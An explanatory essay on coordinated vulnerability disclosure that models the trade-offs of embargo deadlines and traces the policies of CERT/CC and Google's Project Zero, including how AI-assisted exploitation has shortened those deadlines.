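# Embargo lengths in vulnerability disclosure, and what happens to them when no patch is possible

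## How a vulnerability embargo works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it before telling the public. The embargo is the period between the private report and publication, when the people who know of the flaw agree to keep its details secret. They keep them secret because a good description of a flaw helps attackers as well as the engineers who repair the software, and attackers can often act on it sooner.

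### Terms and people

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988, and its guides define the main terms. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. In practice this is usually an unintended feature that lets an attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible. A vulnerability can result from a programming mistake, a design decision, or an unexpected interaction between two systems that each work properly alone. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. The effect may be an attack or only a demonstration that the vulnerability exists.

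A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A mitigation reduces the danger but leaves the flaw in place, as when a company switches off the affected feature. A remedy is anything that ends the hazard, such as a patch.

The finder discovers the flaw, and the vendor maintains the product. A coordinator is a third party that passes information between them. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* adds the deployer, such as a hospital's IT department or anyone with a phone, who has to install the patch. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company that runs its own software is both vendor and deployer.

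A vulnerability embargo has no legal force. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement among peers, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract and can carry penalties. Participants may leave an embargo at any time, but the others may then exclude them from the next case. An embargo should also have an exact end date and time, after which participants may publish but don't have to. A disclosure deadline differs from an embargo because it needs no agreement. The finder sets a date when reporting the flaw and will publish on that date whether or not a patch exists.

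### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher, Ines, is testing a document viewer that ten million people use. The viewer sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the name of each font in a document, but it copies in the whole name, however long it is. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully built document can exploit this to make the viewer run instructions chosen by the document's author. Ines discovers the flaw on 1 March, when a malformed file crashes the program. She spends two days building a document that makes the viewer open the computer's calculator, a customary and harmless way to prove that a stranger's code can run.

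On 3 March Ines sends the vendor a report and tells it she will publish on 1 June, 90 days later. Her report contains a pared-down demonstration, a description of the problem and an assessment of its impact, all of which belong in an ideal report according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

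If the vendor had not answered, she could have gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC first checks a report and decides whether to take it on. It declines some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the staff. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and plans a publication date. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to alert the companies that build on the vulnerable product, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes.

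In this case the vendor answers. On 10 March its security staff open the document, see the calculator appear, rank the flaw against the other reports in their queue and assign it to a developer. The fix is a few lines long, since the viewer only has to check the length of the name before copying it. The developer also looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, as CISA recommends, and finds it in the part that reads captions.

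Testing a patch takes longer than writing it. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026), who works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, explains why vendors are reluctant to rush testing. A bad update can corrupt people's data or "brick" a device, which then can't receive the correction and has to go back to the manufacturer or the shop. Users who lose a working feature to one security update are less likely to install the next. If a test fails, the developer may have to rewrite the patch and start testing again. Some updates also need another company's approval, as when a mobile carrier reviews a phone update.

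A vendor that has planned ahead can protect people in the meantime. Silvanovich describes feature flags, which are switches in a program that the vendor controls from its own server. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw became public. The maker of the document viewer could turn off embedded fonts in the same way, though some documents would look worse for a few weeks.

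The patch goes out on 4 May. Many devices check for updates only at set intervals, and people put off restarting their computers, so on 1 June a third of the ten million users still have the old version. The delay between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Ines publishes on 1 June, as she said she would.

| Stage | Who knows of the flaw | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
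| Discovery, 1 March | Ines, and anyone who has found it independently | Attack every copy of the viewer, but only if the attacker is one of those independent finders |
| Private report, 3 March | Also the vendor's security staff, and a coordinator if there is one | The same, or steal the report |
| Confirmation on 10 March, then patch development and testing | Also developers, testers and outside reviewers | The same, with more people from whom the details could leak |
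| Release of the patch, 4 May | Anyone who compares the old version with the new one | Work out the flaw from the patch and attack users who have not installed it |
| Installation, from 4 May | The same people | The same, against fewer users each day |
| Publication of details, 1 June | Everyone | Skip the detective work and attack the remaining third |

During March and April, secrecy hinders only attackers who would have learned of the flaw from a publication. Ines's silence doesn't hinder an attacker who found it in February, but it does leave users without a warning.

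Releasing the patch on 4 May also gives attackers a description of the flaw. An attacker who sees that the new version checks the length of font names can guess what happens in a version that doesn't. Working this out used to take skilled people some time. By November 2026 language models had shortened the work so much that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, called zero time between patch and exploit a reasonable, though imperfect, model of how attackers behave. If she is right, users who are slow to update are in danger from 4 May onwards, and the four further weeks of silence do little to protect them.

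Real cases don't always follow this order. An advisory sometimes comes out before any patch exists. With open-source software, anyone can read the code, so the fix may be visible before ordinary users have a version they can install. Many people install a patch only because they have heard about the flaw, so far fewer install a silent fix, in which the vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns against silent fixes for this reason.

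### Three rules for ending the secrecy

Under the oldest rule, the finder reports the flaw and waits to publish until the vendor has a patch ready, however long that takes. The premise, as Project Zero (2019) puts it, is that publishing any earlier exposes users to attack for no good reason. If the maker of the document viewer saves the patch for its next major version in the autumn, Ines keeps quiet until then.

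The opposite rule is full disclosure, under which the finder publishes everything immediately, possibly without telling the vendor. Under this rule, Ines would have posted her document on 3 March. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) gives three arguments for full disclosure: attackers may already be using the flaw, publication lets people protect themselves that same day, and public embarrassment makes vendors hurry. A reader who commented on Google's post pointed out that only administrators who follow security news and can change their systems without testing the change first can protect themselves immediately. Most home users have never heard of the mailing lists where flaws are published.

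An embargo gives the vendor a fixed period to deal with a vulnerability before the finder publishes it. In November 2026, Project Zero allowed 90 days and had already scheduled cuts to 60 and then 30. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the AI company Anthropic went straight to 30 days for serious flaws. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes some form of fixed period as the norm in nearly all coordinated disclosure.

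Finders began setting their own disclosure timetables mostly because they were disappointed with the results of letting vendors set them. According to Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide for more than a decade. Many patches took over six months, some never came, and evidence grew that attackers were finding many of the same flaws.

The names for these rules can mislead readers of the older literature. Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the rule that the vendor decides, whereas CERT/CC and CISA use it for the whole practice of private reporting, including deadlines. In 2010, "responsible disclosure" meant waiting for the vendor, and Google objected that the name made anyone who refused to wait look irresponsible. By 2024, some writers used it for a fixed period followed by publication.

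Other finders never tell anyone, hoping that attackers won't find the same flaw. It is hard to say whether this works. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data are scarce because these flaws are kept secret.

### What a publication contains

"Publishing" a flaw can mean anything from saying that it exists to releasing a working attack. In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor it had notified and when the deadline would fall. This helps attackers little, because all complicated software has flaws and the announcement does not show where this one is. It does help companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, since they know to expect a patch that they will have to pass on.

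An advisory names the product and the affected versions, rates the severity and explains what users should do. It normally carries a CVE identifier, a standard reference number for a publicly known vulnerability. Many organisations learn what they need to patch from scanning software that depends on databases of CVE entries, so they can miss a patch that has no number. The purpose of an advisory is to get people to act, so CERT/CC holds that it must contain at least enough detail for them to do so. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) warn in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that an advisory with no action to recommend can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives.

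The next level of disclosure is the technical detail, which in the invented case would be the 256 bytes, the missing check and the kind of document that triggers the spill. Finders who withhold it, a practice CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, hope to slow attackers down until users have the patch. Project Zero argues that once a patch is out, withholding the detail mainly hurts defenders, because attackers will recover it by taking the patch apart, whereas a hospital's IT department lacks the resources for that analysis and needs someone to give it the results. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on there being a patch. Until one exists, attackers don't have this shortcut, and the technical detail may be exactly what they are missing.

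The last level is demonstration code, like the document that opens the calculator. Defenders can run it to check that a patch works, or study it to learn what an attack would look like on their network. Criminals can run it too, but Project Zero argues that its demonstrations almost always cover one step of an attack that needs several, and that anyone skilled enough to build the remaining steps could have managed without the help. Project Zero had published this argument by July 2025. In November 2026 Silvanovich, writing for the same team, reported that language models had made attackers faster at both finding and exploiting flaws. The work of turning a demonstration into a usable attack therefore probably protects people less than it did when Project Zero first made the argument.

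### When no patch will come

This process assumes that someone can eventually repair the product. A dangerous capability of an AI model is something the model can do that could help cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws at scale or assisting weapons work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that people can misuse the most advanced models to exploit vulnerabilities. A developer can add safeguards (filters, refusal training or access rules), but these block the use of a capability without removing it from the model. Someone who discovers a dangerous capability must decide whom to tell and when, as Ines did, but has no date like 4 May to wait for. If no patch will come, it is unclear when secrecy should end.

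## Why set a deadline instead of waiting for the patch

In the invented case of the document viewer, Ines told the vendor on 3 March that she would publish on 1 June, whether or not a patch was ready. If the patch had slipped to July, she would have revealed a flaw to attackers before users could fix it, and waiting another month would have avoided this. A small model helps explain why anyone would make such a promise.

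### A model of the choice

Rediscovery happens when someone else, possibly an attacker, independently finds the same flaw. The model compares the danger of rediscovery during the embargo with the danger of publishing before there is a patch.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Days from the private report to the deadline |
| λ (lambda) | Rate at which attackers rediscover the flaw |
| μ(T) (mu) | Rate at which a patch arrives, which may be higher when T is short |
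| h_s | Daily harm to users while an attacker secretly holds the flaw |
| h_p | Daily harm to users once the flaw is public and still unpatched |

A rate of 1/50 a day means roughly a one-in-fifty chance of the event each day, so the average wait is 50 days. For simplicity, we assume that no attacker has the flaw when Ines reports it and that all harm stops when the patch comes out. The second assumption leaves out the patch gap.

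Suppose the vendor ignores deadlines, so that μ is the same whatever T is, and there is no patch on day T. If Ines publishes, users suffer h_p that day. If she stays silent, they suffer h_s only if an attacker has found the flaw by then, which has probability 1 − e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The average harm from silence that day is therefore h_s × (1 − e^(−λT)), which can't exceed h_s because a probability can't exceed 1. If h_p is greater than h_s, silence does less harm on day T and, for the same reason, on every later day until the patch arrives, so Ines should never publish before then.

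This holds however fast attackers rediscover flaws. Even if Ines knew that an attacker had found the flaw, publishing would only replace h_s with the larger h_p. This is a problem for the usual defence of deadlines, which rests on rediscovery. Project Zero accepts that a vendor could take its time if only the vendor and the finder knew of the flaw. Rediscovery is a good reason for the vendor to hurry, but it is a reason for the finder to publish only if publication, or the threat of it, makes the vendor patch faster or lets users protect themselves.

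Users can sometimes do a lot to protect themselves once warned. Let w be the share who do so after publication, for instance by switching off embedded fonts, and let k be the factor by which attacks on everyone else increase. Then h_p = (1 − w) × k × h_s. If half the users act and attacks on the rest rise by half, h_p is 0.75 × h_s, and publishing is the better choice if Ines is more than 75% sure that an attacker has the flaw.

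k is probably much larger than that. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which attacks on a flaw increased by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. If attacks increase a hundredfold, 99% of users have to protect themselves for disclosure to break even, even when an attacker certainly has the flaw already. A warning can therefore justify early publication when attacks are under way and the mitigation is easy to apply. For an ordinary flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting, the case for a deadline must depend mostly on its effect on μ, the speed of the patch.

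### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The more likely others are to rediscover a flaw, the more harm a slow vendor does. Researchers usually report this as the share of flaws rediscovered within a year. If that share is p, the daily rate λ is −ln(1 − p)/365, and the chance of rediscovery within T days is 1 − e^(−λT).

An annual rediscovery rate of 5.7% is equivalent to about 1.4% over 90 days, and an annual rate of 20% to about 5.4%. At these rates, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents at most three or four flaws in a hundred from being rediscovered before disclosure. Now suppose that attackers rediscover half of the remaining flaws each month, an illustrative rate meant to represent many people running similar AI models over the same code. They would rediscover 50% of flaws within 30 days and 87.5% within 90, so the shorter deadline would prevent more than a third of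 all flaws from being rediscovered before disclosure.

The 5.7% comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had rare access to the records of a private group of exploit developers that they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for flaws that were unpatched when BUSBY found them. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that keeps a stock of secret flaws and regularly discards those that outsiders have made public. With yearly reviews, it would discard a median of 5.76% of its stock each time.

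With reviews every 90 days, the median was 0.87%, lower than the 1.4% that the formula gives. The gap is partly due to using medians. When Ablon and Bogart shortened the interval to 30 days, the median fell to zero because in many of those months no flaw in the collection became public. A median of zero doesn't mean that a flaw runs no risk in its first month.

In the same study, Ablon and Bogart also estimated from the 127 exploits with suitable dates that an exploit survives for an average of 6.9 years before its flaw becomes public, assuming a constant risk. At that rate, about 13.5% of flaws would be rediscovered within a year and 3.5% within 90 days, more than double the headline rate. The difference probably comes from the averaging and from the sample, since the survival estimate leaves out flaws whose fate was uncertain and flaws that vendors removed by chance when rewriting code.

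In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched vendors' records for flaws that two separate parties had reported. Among 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, but that figure rests on 57 flaws and incomplete records. For example, two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them.

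The often-quoted 20% figure comes from the first version of the study, published in July 2017. Naked Security, the security company Sophos's news site, reported the study's range as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues revised the figures that October after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After the revision, an annual rate of 20% fits Android but is too high for the rest.

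The timing in these records matters more for deadlines than the annual totals. For Android, someone else had reported 13.9% of the flaws within a month and 20.2% within three. A constant rate that reached 21.9% in a year would give only about 6% in 90 days. Chrome shows the same pattern, with 6.9% after one month and 9.5% after three. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes the first weeks look much safer than they were. This is probably because flaws vary in difficulty, so several people find the easy ones almost at once while the hard ones may go unnoticed for years.

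A flaw that has gone a month without being rediscovered may still be found again. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the patch came out, since after that hardly anyone has a reason to report the flaw again, so some of the levelling off after three months may reflect the end of the records.

### Why the two estimates differ

BUSBY's developers wanted flaws they could turn into working attacks, and they may have looked where people who report flaws to vendors seldom look. Ablon and Bogart point out that fuzzing (feeding a program junk data until it crashes) often finds different flaws than reading code does. Many of the reports in the Chrome records came from fuzzing. Herr and colleagues count it as a real rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same tool, which is reasonable because criminals can run that tool too.

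The studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a privately held flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted it as soon as a second person told the vendor. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, that discovery would not have appeared in the RAND figures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how the US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it holds, notes that the rate at which flaws become public is not quite what worries critics of government secrecy.

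Ines wants to know how often an attacker finds a flaw that a well-meaning researcher has already reported. Neither study quite measures this. Attackers don't report their finds to the vendor, so the Chrome and Android records miss those discoveries too, and the true rate could be higher than either study suggests. It could also be lower for some flaws, since the people who report flaws to Google may resemble one another more than they resemble attackers.

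In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of the exploit seller Exodus gave a shorter average lifetime than RAND did, about one year. If exploits are lost at a constant rate, that means a 22% chance of losing one within 90 days. Part of that 22% isn't rediscovery, because an exploit can also stop working when the vendor changes the code for another reason. Still, even before capable AI models arrived, estimates of the chance of rediscovery during a single 90-day embargo already ranged from under 1% to around 20%.

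### What a faster patch is worth

We can estimate how much pressure on the vendor is worth by putting numbers on λ. Suppose a patch takes 180 days on average without a deadline, roughly in line with Project Zero's experience when vendors set the timetable, and that 95.5% of patches arrive in time with a 90-day deadline, which was Project Zero's record up to July 2025. At a constant rate, the average with a deadline is 29 days. Crediting the deadline with the whole improvement is generous, because Project Zero says at least two vendors patched faster or more often in response to its policy but doesn't claim a sixfold gain.

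If Ines waits for the patch, an attacker secretly holds the flaw for an average of 1/μ − 1/(λ + μ) days. The first term is the average time until the patch arrives, and the second is the average time until the patch or the attacker arrives, whichever comes first. A deadline greatly reduces these secret days but exposes users to some public ones. The public days average e^(−μT)/μ, which is the 4.5% chance that the patch misses the deadline multiplied by the average of 29 more days it then takes, or about 1.3 days.

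| Rediscovery rate | Secret days if the finder waits | Secret days with a 90-day deadline | The deadline pays if h_p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 5.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 × h_s |
| 20% a year | 17.8 | 0.4 | 13 × h_s |
| 50% a month | 145 | 10.4 | 103 × h_s |

If a public flaw does five times as much daily harm as a secret one, Ines should wait at the lowest rate of rediscovery and set a deadline at the other two. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented patch times. Rediscovery can't justify publication if the vendor ignores the deadline, but if the vendor responds, faster rediscovery makes each day saved worth more.

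### What the economic theory adds

The model assumes that a shorter T might raise μ. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, derive that effect from the vendor's interests. In their model, a social planner, standing in for a body like CERT/CC, sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release the patch. They prove that the vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, because the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses. The planner can improve the outcome for society by shortening the protected period, which pushes the vendor to release the patch sooner.

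In a hypothetical case, users lose an average of $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public. A tenth of the loss falls on the vendor through refunds and departing customers. Finishing the patch a day sooner costs the vendor $3,000. Even during the embargo this is worthwhile for society, but it would save the vendor only $1,000, so the vendor doesn't do it. After publication, each day of delay costs the vendor $5,000, so a vendor that knows the date in advance will pay to finish before it.

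In one of Arora and colleagues' extensions of the model, a longer protected period doesn't always improve the patch, though vendors often say that a short deadline means a worse one. Another lets some users apply workarounds once they know of the flaw. This gives the planner more leverage and a reason to shorten the period further. Workarounds can also raise the total cost to society, because users who protect themselves can leave the others worse off.

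*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) gives less weight to the threat of publication. In its model, the best policy always gets a single vendor to release a patch, but not because of that threat, and a policy with no time limit can get the same result. The best policy depends on the flaw, on users' costs and on how much the vendor already wants to fix its product. When several vendors share a flaw, even the best policy can't guarantee a patch from each of them. When they do all release patches, the best common deadline lies between those that would suit each vendor alone, so adding vendors doesn't automatically call for more time.

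These results don't really conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, because a vendor can have ample reason to release a patch but little reason to release it soon. Finders adopted deadlines both to get patches released at all and to get them released sooner.

In part of this literature, "disclosure" means a software firm announcing a flaw and issuing an update for it. *Network Security: Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) studies how a firm decides whether to do this. The update protects only the customers who install it, and hackers can study it to attack the rest, so a law that forced firms to disclose would not always make society better off. The paper is sometimes cited in arguments over deadlines, but it is about the patch gap and says little about whether Ines should publish when there is no update to install.

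*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses "disclosure" in the same way, in a game between vendors, users and a hacker, where users decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. An update reveals a flaw to the hacker, which is valuable when flaws are hard to find but matters little when the hacker would have found a way in anyway.

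All these theories take some important numbers as given. Mosk observes that the theoretical work, including that of Arora and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues, mostly treats the probability that someone finds a flaw as a fixed parameter. The theorems hold whatever that probability is, but they aren't enough to determine whether T should be 90 days or 30.

Ines may also find it hard to carry out her threat. If the vendor is late, then by 1 June the threat has already had whatever effect it will have, and she faces the choice in the first version of the model, where μ is fixed and publishing only adds to the harm. A finder who cared only about the users of this one product would probably relent, and a vendor that expected her to relent would have no reason to hurry. The threat works if she will report other flaws in future and wants vendors to believe her. Project Zero, which has reported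 thousands, puts great weight on enforcing its deadlines consistently. A student who only ever reports one flaw has much less to gain by carrying out the threat.

### Does publishing an unpatched flaw help attackers?

The obvious objection to deadlines is that they expose people now so that vendors will behave better in future. Project Zero replies that publishing a small number of unpatched flaws has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. In the model's terms, this means h_p is hardly greater than h_s. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so "a small number" is fair, but its reply also has to hold for the people using software with those 95 flaws.

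Project Zero points out that a published flaw, like its demonstration code, is usually only one link in a chain, and that building the rest takes substantial resources. Attackers with those resources could instead find a flaw of their own or use one of the many others made public in recent weeks. Less skilled attackers prefer to wait for flaws that are easy to use or for someone else's finished exploit to leak. Defenders also start watching for the flaw once it is public, so attackers who use it are more likely to be detected. And because a late vendor usually patches soon after the deadline, attackers have little time to benefit from their work.

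This was a strong argument for the products Project Zero mostly studied. It also fits the figures from BUSBY, whose developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. A late patch released within two weeks of publication would have arrived before most of those exploits were ready. But BUSBY finished almost a third of its exploits within a week, so even experienced people working by hand could sometimes finish one before such a patch arrived.

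Project Zero also says it has seen no substantial difference in opportunistic reuse between flaws it published at a missed deadline and those it published after a patch. This is the most direct evidence for its view, but Project Zero gives no counts, and a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in 95 cases collected over a decade. The comparison also leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

The argument that attackers can substitute one flaw for another depends on the product. An attacker who wants to break into phones in general can choose among many flaws, but one who wants to break into a particular hospital may have no way in except a flaw in the obscure imaging software it runs. Publishing that flaw could put the hospital at risk even if publication makes no difference to attackers on average. The risk is greater if the hospital's vendor is one of the few that take months longer to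 release a patch.

Vendors probably fear publication even when it barely helps attackers, because customers complain and journalists write about the missed deadline. A deadline works best when publication hurts the vendor but does little harm to users, so anything that makes a published flaw easier to exploit makes the deadline work less well.

### What changes when exploits are cheap to write

Language models are the most direct challenge to the premise about how much work an attack takes. Mosk describes Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it looks for weaknesses, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. A skilled researcher used to need weeks for this. If an attacker can do it in a day, a patch that comes two weeks after publication leaves users exposed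 for 13 days, and they can no longer rely on the 22-day median for protection.

The premise that a published flaw is only one link in an exploit chain also gets weaker, because an attacker can use an AI model to look for the missing links and no longer needs rare skill to finish the exploit.

The premise about substitutes may get stronger when flaws are easy to find, because an attacker has more of them to choose from and any one publication matters less. This holds only if defenders don't find and remove the alternatives first, and Mosk has some evidence that they can. Under Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave out the model, large US technology firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about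 two thirds. Attackers do not seem to have reached the extra flaws. But the firms had a much better tool than the public could get, and the result may not last once attackers have something comparable.

Cheap AI therefore raises h_p, which makes publishing an unpatched flaw more dangerous. If attackers have good models, it also raises λ, which makes waiting more dangerous. A higher λ alone doesn't justify a much shorter deadline. Suppose that attackers rediscover half of all flaws each month, and that the vendor already takes 29 days on average and can't go any faster. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 then reduces the average number of secret days from 10.4 to 4.4, but raises the average number of public, unpatched days from 1.3 to 10.3. The shorter deadline leaves users worse off unless it also gets them the patch sooner.

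## Deadlines of 45, 90 and 120 days, and what stops the clock

In the model, a deadline was a single number, T. A policy used in practice must also specify when the count starts, whether a patch changes the publication date, and how much the finder publishes at the end. These choices can matter as much as the number. The maker of the document viewer released its patch on 4 May, 62 days after Ines's report. Depending on whose policy she followed, details of the flaw would have come out as early as 2 April or as late as 3 June, with no change in the vendor's work.

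### CERT/CC's 45 days

*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to the security-flaw mailing list Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after first hearing of them, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". Until then, CERT/CC had not disclosed flaws that had no patch, according to *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000).

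Some well-known finders at the time gave vendors only a few hours' notice before publishing an exploit, while software makers argued that nobody should discuss a flaw openly until the patch was out. Cory Cohen of CERT/CC told Luening that the 45-day deadline was a middle-of-the-road decision, and said CERT/CC would not publish exploits. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, called the change a step in the right direction. Other experts doubted it would alter how software companies disclosed flaws in their own products.

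The rule is still in force. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publishing without a patch on the grounds that, in CERT/CC's experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to get them published often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. This argument is different from the one about putting pressure on vendors. In the model, the alternative to publication was silence, but a coordinator can't guarantee silence because the finder can publish alone. If an impatient finder would post a working exploit on day 60, a sober notice from CERT/CC on day 45 may do less harm, even with no patch.

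The 45 days start when CERT/CC receives the report, which it then forwards to the vendor as soon as practical. If forwarding takes a week, the vendor has 38 days left. CERT/CC considers 45 days pretty tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. A patch does not formally affect the date, though CERT/CC will negotiate another schedule when it has to. It publishes a Vulnerability Note, which can include a statement from the vendor even if the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

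### Project Zero's first three rules

Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day limit, twice as long as CERT/CC's. Google (2015) then applied the same rule to all its researchers. They tell the vendor about a flaw immediately, and the details become public after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a patch. For comparison, Google listed CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 days and the 120 days of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Like CERT/CC, Google called its choice middle-of-the-road. Both organisations seem to have picked a length that vendors could meet with some effort. Neither estimated how quickly attackers would find the same flaws.

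Project Zero publishes a flaw by opening the original report, with its full technical description, in its public tracker. Under the 2014 rule, it could do this as soon as a patch was released. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, the details might appear when hardly any users had installed it. Some vendors thought this harmful, but Project Zero disagreed because attackers could already study the patch. The rule also let each researcher decide when a flaw counted as fixed, and some vendors who dealt with several researchers found the decisions unpredictable.

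Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, announced a one-year trial of a simpler rule, "Full 90". For flaws reported from 1 January 2020, Project Zero would publish the details on day 90, whether the vendor finished its patch on day 20 or day 90. The old policy had concentrated on getting patches written quickly, but the trial also aimed for more thorough patches and wider installation. Project Zero worried that haste led vendors to fix flaws superficially, so that an attacker could revive an old exploit with a small change. With a fixed date, a vendor had the full 90 days to look for the underlying mistake, and one that feared early publication could finish sooner to give its users more time to install the patch.

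Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long vendors took to develop patches, and vendors still objected that details came out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore adopted the 90+30 rule, which set an explicit period for installing patches. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. If there was no patch by day 90, it published that day. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, with publication on day 77.

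The patch again affected when details were published, but it now delayed publication instead of triggering it, as it had before 2020. Leaving extensions aside, a patch on day 90 kept the details secret until day 120, but if the patch came on day 91, the details had already been public for a day. Vendors therefore had a strong reason to finish by day 90 but almost no reason to finish much earlier, because a patch on day 20 earned the same 30 days. Under Full 90, each day a vendor saved had given users another day to install the patch. If vendors had responded to that incentive in 2020, Project Zero might have kept the policy.

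Willis called 90+30 a slight regression in terms of publishing speed, and meant to lower both numbers over time. The likely next step was 84+28 in 2022, partly because both numbers are multiples of seven. A flaw reported on a Monday reaches day 90 on a Sunday, which is an inconvenient day to publish, but it reaches day 84 on another Monday. That change was never made, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

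The one change in between, the early notices that Project Zero introduced in July 2025, did not alter the deadlines. The notices were meant to shorten what Willis called the "upstream patch gap", for example the wait while phone makers build a chipmaker's repaired driver into their own updates.

### Full X

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero stopped making its disclosure date depend on the patch, for the second time. Under the new policy, which Silvanovich calls "Full X", it publishes the details X days after reporting a bug, whether or not the bug has been patched. X started at 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero shortened the limit because language models had sped up attackers, and it made the date fixed partly so that it and the vendors could automate the process.

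The table shows when the details come out for three possible patches.

| Rule | Patch on day 10 | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019, publication at the patch | Day 10 | Day 47 | Day 90 |
| 90+30 | Day 40 | Day 77 | Day 120 |
| Full 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 30 | Day 30 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 60 days before the patch |

If a vendor patches before day 60, the details stay secret longer under Full 90 than they did under 90+30. With a patch on day 10, users have 80 days to install it before the details come out, up from 30. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reported that the extra month for installation was gone, which is true for a vendor that patches on day 90.

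This fits awkwardly with the reasons for the change. Silvanovich argues that attackers now reverse-engineer patches so quickly that withholding the details can endanger users by creating a false sense of secrecy. If she is right, the fastest vendors now get 80 days of false secrecy, unless they ask Project Zero to publish earlier, which the policy allows. The problem shrinks under Full 60, where details stay private for more than a month after a patch only if it arrives before day 30, and disappears under Full 30. It looks like a temporary side effect of using one simple date for everybody.

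Full 90 also brings back the incentive that made no significant difference in 2020, but this time the patch deadline will get shorter too. A vendor that usually takes 60 days to patch will have to speed up before 2028, or Project Zero will publish its flaws before they are fixed.

Before settling the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They worried mainly that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers unpatched flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also worried that some vendors would decide they couldn't meet the limit and stop trying. If a vendor gives up on a deadline, it adds the risk of early publication without speeding up the patch.

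Vendors also feared that a very short limit would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from other people. This was already happening under the old limit, and Project Zero had acknowledged by 2025 that some vendors prioritized its reports at the expense of those without deadlines. It proposed that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by impact. That might work if vendors have enough engineers to meet most of the deadlines, but otherwise it would only change which flaws are disclosed without a patch.

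### Why "is it fixed?" no longer matters to the date

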